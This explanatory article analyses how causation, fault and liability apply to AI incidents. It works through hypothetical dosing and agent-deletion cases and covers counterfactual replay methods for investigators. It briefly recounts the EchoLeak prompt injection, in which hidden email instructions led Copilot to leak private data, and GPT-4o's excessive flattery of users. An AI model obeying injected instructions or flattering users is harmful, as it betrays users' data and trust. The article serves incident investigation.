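# Necessary but insufficient causes in AI incidents: investigation, liability and reporting

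## What is a necessary but insufficient cause?

A necessary but insufficient cause of an event is one without which the event would not have happened, but which could not have produced it alone. The idea comes from the philosophy of causation, and lawyers, epidemiologists and accident investigators all use versions of it. It matters for AI because AI systems rarely cause harm alone. A model produces an output, such as text, a score, a classification or an action through a software tool. Then somebody acts on the output, or a safeguard fails to stop it, and a person gets hurt. Investigators, courts and regulators have to work out what the output contributed.

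In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an assistant model to suggest drug doses. The model suggests 50 milligrams of a drug for a patient who should get 5 (M). A nurse enters the figure into the ordering system (N). The pharmacy has an automatic check that blocks any dose above a set limit, but someone switched it off a week ago and it is still off (C). The patient receives the drug and is injured. The injury occurs only if all three conditions hold. If the model had suggested the right dose, the nurse would have entered it. A nurse who doubted the figure would have phoned the doctor, and a working check would have stopped the order.

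A *necessary condition* of a harm is something without which the harm would not have occurred in the actual circumstances. M meets that description, and so do N and C. A *sufficient condition* guarantees the harm, and none of the three does that. Together they do, which makes them a *sufficient set*: a group of conditions that jointly guarantee the harm. Each condition can be present or absent, so there are eight possible combinations, and the patient comes to harm in exactly one of them. The rule for the case is

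injury if and only if (M and N and C),

and the order of the letters makes no difference to it. The suggestion came from a machine, the entry was a human act, and the missing check was a state of affairs that had lasted a week. Yet all three stand in the same relation to the injury. Anyone who wants to single out one of them as *the* cause needs a reason from outside the logic, such as who had a duty to do what, or what was unusual that evening.

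An AI system's output can be necessary for a harm without being sufficient for it. This is the ordinary case, because hardly any cause is sufficient alone. John Stuart Mill built a theory of causation on this point in 1843. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021), he held that an effect usually needs several factors, some present and some absent, and he used "cause" only for the whole set. Most later writers also call each factor a cause. *The causal pie model*, which applies the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's scheme to biology, gives the example of an electric light that needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a grid and a power source. Each of the five counts as 100% responsible for the light, so the total is 500%, and responsibility may not divide into shares of a fixed whole. The tuberculosis bacterium is likewise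 necessary for tuberculosis but does not produce the disease alone, as *Assessing causality in epidemiology* points out, and doctors still consider it a cause.

For the same reason, no one is cleared just because their part was not sufficient to cause the injury. The firm that made the model can truthfully say that the suggestion would have hurt no one if the nurse had questioned it. The nurse can say that the entry would have hurt no one if the check had been on, and whoever switched off the check can say that doing so would have hurt no one if the suggestion had been right. If this argument cleared one of them, it would clear all three, which would leave the injury without a cause.

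In English and American law, a wrongdoer who supplied one necessary factor in a harm is commonly liable for the whole harm, even if that factor was not sufficient by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes harms with several factors, each necessary and only jointly sufficient, as the "garden-variety" case. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, covers such causes in a model jury instruction, *10.3 Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined*, which draws on the Supreme Court's 2020 decision in *Bostock v. Clayton County*. Jurors are told that events often have several "but-for causes", the lawyers' name for necessary conditions, and that a but-for cause need not be the only cause or even the main one. If one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn, each may be a but-for cause of the collision. The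 instruction governs job discrimination, so it does not settle what an injured patient could recover, but its account of causes is not specific to employment.

Showing that something was necessary for an event is not enough to show that it was a cause, at least as most people use the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of oxygen in the air over England and the obesity of Henry VIII. Both were probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada, but few people would call either a cause of it. Likewise, the patient's admission to hospital was necessary for the overdose. An investigator who has shown that an output was necessary has therefore learned only a little about what caused the incident.

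### The short-circuit and the house fire

The standard analysis of causes that are neither strictly necessary nor sufficient comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), he imagined a house fire that experts attribute to an electrical short-circuit. Mackie proposed that the experts mean the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a larger condition that was enough to cause the fire, and that this larger condition was only one of several that could have been enough. The short-circuit was not enough by itself, because it would not have started the fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. It was not strictly necessary either, because an overturned oil stove would also have set the house on fire.

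Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, meaning an **i**nsufficient but **n**ecessary part of a condition that is itself **u**nnecessary but **s**ufficient. Let P be the result, A the candidate cause, X whatever else A needs to produce P, and Y all the other ways P can come about. Then A is an INUS condition of P when P occurs exactly if (A and X) or Y occurs, and neither A nor X is sufficient without the other. In the dose case, A is the model's suggestion, and X is the nurse's entry together with the disabled check. The case as first described has no Y, because the injury can come about in only one way. In a real hospital, there are many other ways it could happen, such as a doctor misplacing a decimal point or an infusion pump running too fast.

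On this account, saying that the suggestion caused the injury usually involves four claims: the suggestion belongs to a set of conditions that suffices for such an injury, the suggestion was made, the rest of the set was in place, and no other sufficient set, such as one involving a faulty pump, was present. Anyone who disputes the finding has to dispute at least one of these claims. But the investigator does not have to list every member of X or Y. Mackie thought it a merit of the analysis that people can know something was a cause despite many gaps in their knowledge of the remaining conditions, much as they can know someone is at the door without knowing who.

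An INUS condition is weaker than a strictly necessary one, without which the result never occurs. A few causes are strictly necessary. Nobody contracts yellow fever without the yellow fever virus, though the virus is still not sufficient, because some people are immune. The short-circuit is not strictly necessary, since another set of conditions could have caused the same fire. Nor is the model's suggestion, if Y contains at least one other sufficient set. Doctors and nurses made tenfold dosing errors long before any hospital had an assistant model, so a developer can rightly say that overdoses do not depend on models. But that does not settle whether *this* patient would have had *this* overdose without the suggestion. If no other sufficient set was present that evening, the patient would not have had it, and the suggestion was necessary in the only sense an investigator usually needs.

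Sometimes another sufficient set is present. In one of Mackie's examples, lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette butt into the same straw. Either would have been enough to start the fire, so neither was necessary, and people hesitate over what to call the cause. For such cases lawyers have the NESS test, a relative of the INUS condition. It counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set that was actually present.

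Every causal claim also has a background, which Mackie, borrowing from the philosopher John Anderson, called the *causal field*. If a man exposed to radiation develops skin cancer, the radiation may explain why he has it now and did not have it before, but it cannot explain why he has it when other men with the same exposure do not. The same applies to the dose case. If one investigator asks why this patient came to harm when others on the ward that week did not, the disabled check (C) is part of the background because it was off for all of them, and the model's error appears to be the cause. If another investigator compares this hospital with one across town, where the same model makes the same error and a working check catches it, the error is part of the background and the disabled check appears to be the cause. Neither investigator is wrong. Mackie thought it largely arbitrary whether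 a given feature counts as a condition or as part of the field, so a finding that names a single cause often depends on an unstated choice of comparison.

The analysis has a well-known flaw, which Mackie himself discussed. Factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock, and a moment later workers in London go home. With enough surrounding conditions added, the hooters belong to a set that is always followed by the Londoners' departure, so they count as an INUS condition of it, even though they do not cause it and the hour causes both. Similarly, a wrong body weight in a hospital patient's record might produce both the model's bad suggestion and an inflated line on the pharmacy bill, and the inflated bill would then accompany the injury as regularly as the suggestion does. Mackie's repair was to require that a cause be *causally prior* to its effect, which roughly means that someone could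 have prevented the effect by preventing the cause. Silencing the Manchester hooters would not have kept the Londoners at work, and correcting the bill would not have prevented the injury. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mackie doubted that a full analysis of priority could succeed, but the rough version is probably enough for an incident inquiry.

### Incomplete causes and chancy causes

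The model's suggestion did not guarantee the injury because other conditions also had to hold. Such a cause is *incomplete*. Other causes are *chancy*, meaning that they only make the effect more probable, even when every other condition is in place. Smoking causes lung cancer although many smokers never develop it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives two possible reasons for such irregularities. Smokers may differ in relevant ways, such as genetic susceptibility. Or the world may not be deterministic, in which case even a complete list of conditions would not determine who falls ill.

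The two are easy to confuse, because they can produce the same numbers. Suppose that M, N and C all hold but that a tenfold dose of the drug injures only 30 patients in 100. Perhaps the thirty have weak kidneys, which nobody measured. Then the overdose is an incomplete cause, and adding weak kidneys to the set restores the guarantee. Or perhaps nothing at all distinguishes the thirty from the seventy, and the overdose is a chancy cause. If the kidneys are the explanation, an investigator has one more condition to find and the hospital has one more thing to screen for. If chance is, there is nothing further to find. (Language models bring in chance at an earlier point as well. Most of them pick words partly at random, so the same request might have yielded 5 milligrams on another try. But that is a chance of M's occurring, and it has no bearing on what M leads to once it has occurred.)

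When an outcome depends partly on chance, no set of conditions is sufficient for it, so Mackie's definition does not apply as it stands, but a cause can still be necessary. In a later book, *The Cement of the Universe* (1974), Mackie gives the example of a machine that sells sweets. It never gives out a bar without a coin, but sometimes it takes the coin and gives nothing, though nothing is broken. When a bar does drop, the coin caused it. According to *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, Mackie concluded that the ordinary idea of a cause does not require sufficiency in any strong sense. The overdose is like the coin if the injury never occurs at the correct dose, because it had only a 30% chance of injuring the patient, but the patient would have been unharmed without it.

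Necessity is harder to establish if 2 patients in 100 suffer the same injury at the correct dose. The overdose then raised the risk from 2 in 100 to 30 in 100, but this patient might have been injured anyway. An investigator can only hope to estimate the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the harm would not have occurred without the output, given that both occurred.

Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Causality and determination* (2002), a reprint of a 1971 lecture, that an effect derives from its cause and that necessity is not part of what causality means. Necessity here means that the cause compels the effect, which is called sufficiency in the dose case. Anscombe and Mackie agree that a cause need not guarantee its effect, so neither supports the plea of insufficiency.

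The idea that causes produce their effects gives some reason to doubt that M, N and C are alike. The *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* contain a similar objection, that people's basic idea of a cause is production and Mackie was wrong to start from necessity. The suggestion led to the entry and the entry led to the drug in the patient's vein, whereas a check that is off produces nothing and only fails to prevent the harm. This objection has some force. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law often treats someone who stops a lifeguard from reaching a swimmer as a cause of the drowning. Whoever switched off the pharmacy's check did much the same. If the hospital had never bought a check, the law would be slower to find a cause, since it usually imposes no liability for failing to prevent harm unless there was a duty to prevent it.

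### Cause, fault, and the duty to pay or report

What caused an injury, who is at fault for it, and who must pay for it or report it are separate questions, but people often confuse them. People who say "the model caused it" often mean that the firm behind the model should pay. Others treat "the nurse should have noticed" as proof that the model's output was not a cause, but the output can be a cause even if the nurse was at fault.

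Whether someone's conduct was necessary for an injury is a separate question from whether they were at fault, because fault depends on how the conduct compares with a standard. Suppose the hospital had told its nurses in writing to accept the model's figures unless the automatic check flagged them, and had told nobody that the check was off. The nurse's entry would still have been necessary for the injury, but the nurse may have done nothing wrong. Or suppose the firm that made the model skipped a safety test it had promised to run, but the test would not have caught this error. The firm would be at fault, even though skipping the test made no difference to the patient.

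Whether someone must pay for harm depends on legal rules, which add their own requirements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual account is that English and American law requires both a *cause in fact*, which the but-for test normally identifies, and a *proximate cause*, which excludes consequences that are too remote, freakish or coincidental. Legal theorists dispute whether the second requirement concerns causation or is a matter of policy. A hospital may have to pay for a nurse's mistake even if no manager did anything wrong. A duty to report may arise before anyone knows the cause.

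Fault and legal duties fall on people and organisations, so it helps to name the usual parties. The *developer* is the firm that made the model. The *deployer* is the organisation that put it to use, here the hospital. The *user* is the person who prompted the model or acted on its output, here the nurse. The three conditions in the dose case do not match these parties one to one. The deployer was responsible for the disabled check. The user made the entry, but as the deployer's employee and under its instructions. Even the faulty suggestion may involve more than one party, because the developer trained the model while the hospital chose which patient records to give it. Outside institutions, one party often has more than one role. When someone at home asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take, the developer and the deployer may be the same firm, the user may also be the patient, and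 there is no pharmacy check.

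## When does the "would it have happened anyway" test fail?

The *but-for test* is the usual way to find out whether an act or output was necessary for a harm. An investigator imagines the case without it, puts something else in its place, and works out whether the harm would still have occurred. In the dose case, the model's suggestion, the nurse's entry and the disabled check were each necessary by this test.

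The test goes wrong when something else would have produced the harm anyway. A real cause can then fail the test. The legal scholar Richard Wright argued in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001) that the test works well for identifying causes but badly for ruling them out. Whatever passes it is a cause, leaving aside coincidences and remote background conditions.

### Two fires, a backup and a web search

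In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway*, a Wisconsin case from 1927, two large fires merged and burned down the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, like the lightning and the cigarette butt in Mackie's barn. Neither fire therefore passes the but-for test, which seems to imply that nothing caused the loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, English and American courts uniformly reject that conclusion. They hold a culpable person liable when another culpable person was responsible for the second sufficient cause, and almost always when that cause was natural.

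Sometimes a cause is neither necessary nor sufficient. Wright discusses *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a 1904 New York case in which 26 mill owners discharged sewage into a creek. Each discharge was trivial, but the combined stench made the land downstream useless. The court held that the owners had together caused the injury, although no single one had caused it alone. A thousand model-written complaints that swamp a small office would have the same structure if removing any one of them would still have left the office swamped.

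The test also fails when a backup would have caused the same harm. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, gives the example of a trainee assassin who shoots a victim dead while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The victim would have died anyway, so the trainee's shot fails the but-for test, even though the trainee plainly killed the victim. This case differs from that of the two fires, which both burned the property, because the supervisor never fired.

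Another source of the same information is a kind of backup. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which cleaning products give off a toxic gas when mixed, mixes them, and injures a flatmate. The developer replies that the user could have found the same information with a web search. But the chatbot's answer fails the but-for test only if, without it, the user would have looked for the information, found it, and acted on it in the same way. Someone who asked on an impulse might not have searched at all.

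Even if the user would otherwise have searched, the search never took place, just as the supervisor never fired. The user got the information from the chatbot, so the developer's reply does not show that the answer played no part in the injury. If the reply is true, it means that withholding the answer would not have protected the flatmate. That matters to anyone deciding what models should refuse to say, and some AI reporting statutes make an exception for publicly available information.

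### Two nurses and one wrong dose

In a second version of the dose case, two nurses, Ana and Ben, look after the same patient in a hospital that has never had an automatic pharmacy check. The model suggests 50 milligrams instead of 5 (M). Ana enters the model's figure at one terminal (A). At the same moment Ben enters it at another (B), and neither knows what the other is doing. The ordering system merges identical orders, so the patient receives one tenfold dose and is injured. Either entry would have been enough. With the missing check treated as background, the rule is

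injury if and only if M and (A or B).

If the model had suggested 5 milligrams, both nurses would have entered 5 and the patient would have been unharmed, so M passes the but-for test. If either Ana or Ben had entered nothing, the other's order would still have gone through, so M is the only but-for cause of the three.

An investigator who stopped there would report that a model's output injured the patient and that nothing the nurses did contributed. The second finding would be wrong, because the model's suggestion reached the patient only through the nurses' entries. The hospital might then correct the model but not the nurses' habit of entering its figures without reading them.

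The nurses pass the test as a pair, since the injury would not have occurred if neither had entered the figure. But an investigator who tests groups needs a rule for who belongs in them. If a visitor sneezed at the same moment, Ana, Ben and the visitor would also pass as a group, even though the sneeze had nothing to do with the injury.

### The NESS test

NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the core of the test in 1959, and Wright developed it in a 1985 article. In Wright's later version, a condition contributed to a result if and only if it belonged to a set of conditions that actually held and together guaranteed the result, but would not have done so without it. It does not matter whether the result would have happened anyway. If only one sufficient set was available, the NESS test gives the same answer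 as the but-for test.

For the two nurses, the test runs as follows.

1. List the conditions that actually held: M, A and B, along with ordinary background conditions such as the drug being in stock.
2. Find a set that was sufficient without Ben's entry. M and A together were.
3. Remove A from that set. M alone is not sufficient, because a suggestion that nobody enters injures nobody. So Ana's entry was a cause.
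4. Put A back and remove M. Entering the model's figure does no harm if the figure is right. So the suggestion was a cause.
5. Do the same with M and B. Ben's entry was a cause too.

All three together also make a sufficient set, and neither nurse is necessary to it. But a condition only has to be necessary to one sufficient set, and the visitor's sneeze isn't necessary to any. Ben was still there even when a set leaves him out. Wright stresses that the investigator must check whether anything outside the set actually stopped it from operating, and Ben's entry did not stop Ana's.

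The test also explains the decision about the mills. Suppose that the sewage of any ten mills would have ruined the land. Each mill then belongs to a set of ten, and the other nine in that set would not have ruined the land without it.

The result of the test can depend on how the conditions are worded. Here A means that Ana enters whatever figure the model gives. If A meant that Ana enters 50 milligrams, A would be sufficient without M, and the model's suggestion would seem not to be a cause. Beckers avoids this problem by applying the test one link at a time. The suggestion is a NESS cause of Ana's entering 50 milligrams, and her doing so is a NESS cause of the injury. This chain makes the suggestion a cause of the injury.

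Chaining alone counts too many things as causes. Suppose the trainee assassin does lose his nerve and the supervisor shoots. The trainee's failure to shoot led to the supervisor's shot, which led to the death, so the failure counts as a cause of the death, even though the victim would also have died if the trainee had shot. Beckers therefore adds a counterfactual condition that there must have been an alternative that would not have led to the same result by the same route or part of it. The trainee's failure does not meet this condition, but the model's suggestion does, because a correct figure would not have led to the injury by any route.

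### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl took a different approach, which keeps the but-for question but changes the circumstances in which one asks it. Their definition applies to a *causal model*, which is a list of variables with an equation for each one that depends on others. They published versions in 2001 and 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. In the modified version, a candidate is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

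- AC1: The candidate and the harm both actually occurred.
- AC2: If the candidate had been different, with some set of other variables held at their actual values, the harm would not have occurred. The set may be empty.
- AC3: No smaller part of the candidate meets AC1 and AC2.

AC2 requires that the harm does not occur under [X ← x′, W ← w], which sets the candidate cause X to some alternative value x′ and holds the variables W at their actual values w.

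The model's suggestion meets all three conditions. First, the suggestion and the injury both occurred. Second, changing the suggestion to 5 milligrams would have prevented the injury, with nothing else held fixed. Third, the suggestion is a single condition, so there is no smaller part to consider. Halpern proves that every but-for cause meets all three.

Ana's entry meets AC1 but not AC2. If she enters nothing, the injury still occurs, whether or not M and B are held at their actual values. The injury would not occur if Ben also entered nothing, but he did enter the figure, and the modified definition allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. The 2001 and 2005 versions allowed some other values, and would have made each nurse's entry a cause. Under the modified definition, the two entries together meet AC2, and they meet AC3 because neither meets AC2 alone. So the pair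 is a cause, and each nurse's entry is *part of a cause*. Adding the sneeze to the pair would violate AC3.

Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes under the Halpern-Pearl definition. If those parts count as causes, the definition agrees with the NESS test about the two nurses. More generally, Du and Chen (2026) prove in *Audita*, which describes a system for auditing incidents that involve several AI agents, that the parts of Halpern-Pearl causes are exactly the NESS causes whenever the model is *monotone*, meaning that adding a condition never prevents the harm. The Halpern-Pearl definition also distinguishes the suggestion, which is a cause by itself, from the nurses' entries, which are a cause only together. *Audita* converts this difference into numerical degrees of responsibility.

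The definition also works when there is a backup cause. The supervisor did not shoot, so we can hold that fact fixed and ask what would have happened without the trainee's shot. The victim would have lived, so the shot was a cause. Similarly, we can hold fixed that the chatbot user made no web search. The user would not have had the information without the chatbot's answer, so the answer was a cause of the flatmate's injury.

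### Objections to the two tests

The NESS test depends on what "sufficient" means, and Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, complained that the term had no clear definition. He used an example from Wright in which Paula poisons Victoria's tea and Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for Victoria's death, since she will die whether or not someone shoots her first. Under the test, Paula would then be a cause of the death even though Sharon killed Victoria.

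Wright replies that a set is sufficient only if everything in the relevant causal generalisation actually happened. The generalisation about death by poison requires the victim to be alive when the poison takes effect, and Victoria was not. Wright credits the philosopher Richard Fumerton and the legal scholar Ken Kress, who wrote *Causation and the Law* (2001), with showing that this sense of sufficiency needed to be spelled out.

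The reply works, but it assumes some causal knowledge. Someone has to know how poison kills to know what belongs in the generalisation, so the NESS test cannot explain causation to someone with no causal knowledge. Halpern and Pearl's test has the same limit because, as Beckers points out, its equations also encode causal laws. This matters little in the dose case, since pharmacologists know what a tenfold dose does. It matters more when the general law is itself in doubt. For instance, neither test can settle whether months of conversation with a chatbot can bring on a breakdown.

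Halpern proposed a repair that does not rely on the wording of generalisations. A set counts as sufficient only if it stays sufficient when we add any other facts about what happened. The tea is no longer sufficient once we add the fact that Victoria did not live long enough to die of the poison. But Beckers objects that the repaired test misses some but-for causes. For example, when the trainee loses his nerve and the supervisor shoots, the supervisor's shot does not count as a cause of the death.

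A backup that arrives late is a problem for both tests unless the investigator knows how the harm came about. Suppose that Ben enters the dose ten minutes after Ana, when the pharmacy has already filled her order, and the system rejects his as a duplicate. On the NESS test, Ben's entry is not a cause, because the pharmacy never filled his order and so his set is incomplete. For the Halpern-Pearl definition, the investigator has to add variables for whose order the pharmacy filled, which the hospital's records show, because a model with only M, A and B does not distinguish a late entry from a simultaneous one. If we hold fixed that the pharmacy did not fill Ben's order, the patient would have been unharmed without Ana's entry, so hers was a cause and his was not. Du and Chen's *Audita* uses the same kind of information to discard any command whose effect never reached the outcome, and only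 then considers what would have happened otherwise.

The most troubling objection is that the verdict depends on which variables the investigator includes. Go back to the two simultaneous entries, and add a variable S for "Ben's order stands alone", which is true when Ben enters the figure and Ana does not. Now write the rule as

injury if and only if M and (A or S).

The new rule gives the same result as the old one for every combination of M, A and B. But S is actually false, so we may hold it false while removing Ana's entry, and then the injury does not occur. Ana's entry becomes a cause by itself, and Ben's is no longer even part of one. A variable for "Ana's order stands alone" would reverse the verdict. The NESS test has the same problem, since Beckers's formal version of it also does not count Ben's entry as a cause on these equations.

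Halpern considers this a strength, because in his forest fire example, which has the same structure, the choice of variables expresses what the modeller wants to know about how the fire started. That defence is fair if everyone agrees on the question, but in a dispute, Ben's lawyer would want S in the model and Ana's lawyer would not. The best safeguard is to require each variable to describe something that could have made a difference on the ward. Nothing there treated Ben's order differently from Ana's, so an investigator has no reason to include S.

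Leaving variables out matters just as much, because anything the investigator places in Mackie's causal field cannot be counted as a cause. If the model of the second dose case included the missing pharmacy check as a variable, the hospital's failure to buy one would pass the but-for test, as M does. Halpern thinks that disagreements about causes are often disagreements about the model, and that writing the model out at least shows where the parties differ.

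### How to describe the harm, and what to compare the output with

Some lawyers try to rescue the but-for test by describing the harm in more detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this approach to the commentary on the Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal statutes. These lawyers ask whether, without the defendant's fire, the house would still have burned down when, where and in the way it did. With only one fire, it would probably have burned a little differently, so each fire passes the test. Similarly, if the harm to the patient is described as "an injury from an order that two nurses entered", both Ana and Ben pass.

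If the outcome is described in enough detail, almost anything counts as a cause. Wright gives the example of "death while wearing pink suspenders", which makes the suspenders necessary. Such a description also assumes the answer. An investigator who describes the outcome as "an order that two nurses entered" has already decided that both entries matter.

Some details do belong in the description. If, without the model's suggestion, Ana would have misread the chart and entered 20 milligrams, the patient might have had a milder injury. The suggestion was then necessary for the severe injury but not for an injury of some kind. Timing can matter too. If the chatbot user would have found the same recipe two days later, the answer was necessary for the flatmate's injury on Tuesday but perhaps not for an injury that week. Wright says the relevant harm in a lawsuit over a death is the death itself,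 and that its timing affects only the damages. An investigator should settle the description before running the test, and keep only details that would matter to someone who did not yet know the result.

The test also requires choosing what to put in the output's place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a defendant who destroys a ship's life preserver before a sailor drowns. Removing the defendant's act might leave an intact life preserver or one that heavy seas had already destroyed, and the test's answer depends on which we assume.

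When a model gives someone wrong information, it is easy to list other places they could have found it. Suppose a person asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take. The right dose is 5 milligrams, but the chatbot answers 50, and the person takes 50 and is injured. A popular web page gives the same wrong dose, and the person would have relied on it if the chatbot had not replied.

| In place of the wrong answer | What the person would have done | Was the output necessary? |
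|---|---|---|
| Silence | Searched the web, found the misprint and taken 50 milligrams | No |
| A refusal, with advice to ask a pharmacist | Phoned a pharmacist and taken 5 milligrams | Yes |
| The correct answer | Taken 5 milligrams | Yes |
| The web page's answer | Taken 50 milligrams | No |

All four rows are correct. The developer will prefer silence or the web page as the comparison, and the injured person will prefer the correct answer. Under the NESS test, the chatbot's answer contributed to the injury whichever row we choose, because the person relied on that answer when taking the dose and never saw the web page.

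The right comparison depends on the purpose of the inquiry. Someone deciding whether to withdraw the chatbot should compare its answer with what people would do without it. Someone asking whether the error caused the damage should compare the wrong answer with a correct one. An engineer considering a new refusal rule needs to know what people do after a refusal. A court usually compares what happened with what would have happened with careful conduct.

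Du and Chen face the same choice when they ask whether some agents' departures from expected behaviour shifted the blame onto another agent. They measure those departures against a reference standard, such as the vendor's own agent with an unaltered prompt. The standard must be on record before the incident, or the investigator must disclose it, and a finding is valid only relative to that standard. An accident report can do the same by stating that the output was necessary for the injury *compared with a correct answer*.

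## How can an investigator show that an output was necessary?

To apply the but-for test to a real incident, an investigator has to reconstruct the case with a different output, and the order of the steps matters. The investigator first collects the exact prompt, model version, settings, tool calls and logs. The investigator then chooses what to compare the output with, re-runs the system many times with and without the output, and finally estimates what the people involved would have done if the output had been different.

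Re-running software is easier than recreating a person's decision, so we start with a case with only software between the output and the harm. A hypothetical photo-storage firm uses two AI agents (models that act through software tools). The first reads customers' emails and writes a one-line summary of each, and the second acts on the summaries. A customer asks for a copy of her photographs. The first agent writes that she wants her account closed, and the second deletes the account and ten years of pictures. The investigator needs to establish whether the wrong summary was necessary for the loss.

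### Preserving the records

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts the methods that aviation and other industries use to study human error. It sorts the possible causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, each of which calls for different records. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how an agent handled its task, and the term does not imply a human-like mind.

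| Kind of cause | What it covers | Records that bear on it most |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), and the code that connects the model to its tools (the *scaffolding*) | System prompts, scaffolding logs, documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factors | How the user defined the task, the tools, the information available | User prompts, outside material the agent read, tool versions, tool states and errors |
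| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice | Reasoning traces, responses, actions |

Some records bear on all three, including reasoning traces, timestamps and the settings needed to reconstruct the run.

In the photograph case, the scaffolding may have cut off the customer's email after the first paragraph, her wording may have been ambiguous, and the agent may have misread what was left. All three could have happened, and each could have been necessary. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. Ezell and colleagues recount that the company thought several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might together have caused the problem.

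Investigators can use the framework to form hypotheses, but testing them requires records that outsiders seldom have. One of its examples is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could name a likely factor of each kind from public information, but they could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Finding out would require the activity logs and the model's reasoning traces.

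Ezell and colleagues recommend that every incident report give the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings such as the temperature (which controls how random the model's choices are) and the random seed, and basic facts about each tool. Developers and deployers should keep the full logs and the state of each tool before, during and after the incident, and hand them over on request. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept its customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers the option of having nothing stored. An investigator who asks for the logs after six weeks may therefore find them gone. A hurried repair can also destroy evidence, and the EU's AI Act prohibits altering certain systems before telling the authorities.

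Logs are also easy to edit, and everyone who might have to pay has a reason to edit them. In Du and Chen's system, each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on, and the record is sealed at intervals so that later changes can be detected. In their simulations, forged entries in an unsigned log made an innocent party look responsible in all 450 trials. The same forgeries had no effect on the signed log because they failed verification. Deleting entries made the results less precise, but the system flagged each deletion and widened its range of possible answers. The record of a complete incident took up 118 kilobytes, so storage space is not a good reason to avoid keeping one.

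### Changing one thing and re-running

Before the first run, the investigator should write down what will replace the output. The natural choice here is a correct summary: the customer wants a copy of her photographs.

Other changes can answer narrower questions. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) lists four: correcting an error in what the agent has read, inserting an error where there was none, substituting neutral text of the same length, and keeping the words but changing who appears to have written them. The paper cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models corrected a false claim more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points, when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or a stored memory than when it appeared among their own thoughts. If the second agent obeys a summary from a fellow agent but would have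 questioned the same words from a customer, the firm learns about its design as well as its summaries.

The re-run has to start early enough to include the decision that led to the harm. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) points out that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step that decided on it, so examining only the command that deleted the account would be a mistake. Correcting the text is also not enough if the error has already had effects outside it. Suppose that the second agent had deleted half the pictures by the time the re-run begins. With a corrected summary, it would have a request for a copy and a half-empty album, a situation the correct summary would never have led to. The investigator must either start before the summary took effect or restore the pictures as well.

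A single re-run proves little, because a second attempt may go better by chance. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) controlled for this with a placebo, as medical trials do. They collected failed runs by agents doing simulated office work for an online shop, restored each run to the moment before a chosen step, replaced the agent's action, and let the same agent continue to the end. They did this five times, then five more times with the original action as the placebo, and subtracted the second success rate from the first. The subtraction makes a large difference, because replaying the agent's own action at a random step still led to success 27.7% of the time.

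A re-run also has to start from the exact state of the original run, and copying the files may not capture it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states in a test environment where tools failed at random. The restored copies diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Yet the copies matched one another in every state, so an investigator who compared only copies would have missed the problem. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The test used no language model, and the task's final result never changed, so it is still unknown how much such gaps matter for a real agent.

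Real agents are harder to replay. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, a 2026 study of programming agents, 70 of 94 runs replayed exactly. Most of the others had printed something that changes with each run, such as a random token. The researchers dropped them because a run that continues from a different state has a different history.

Exact replay of a language model requires a fixed copy of the model. Du and Chen found that it also requires a server that handles one request at a time, because processing requests together changes how the arithmetic rounds. A company's hosted model seldom allows this, so the investigator usually has to compare rates of harm over many runs instead.

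Suppose that the photographs are lost in 30 of 100 runs with the wrong summary and in 6 of 100 with the correct one. In the other runs with the wrong summary, the second agent opens the original email or asks the customer to confirm. Under the cautious rule that Du and Chen use for hosted models, 100 runs of each kind are too few to show with 95% confidence that this 24-point difference is real. The two rates would have to differ by about 30 percentage points, or the investigator would need about 150 runs of each kind. For an ordinary significance test, 100 runs of each kind would be enough, but the extra runs cost little, so an investigator who expects a dispute might as well do them.

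### Estimating what people would have done

In the first dose case, an investigator has to estimate what the nurse would have done with a different suggestion, because no one can rerun her decision.

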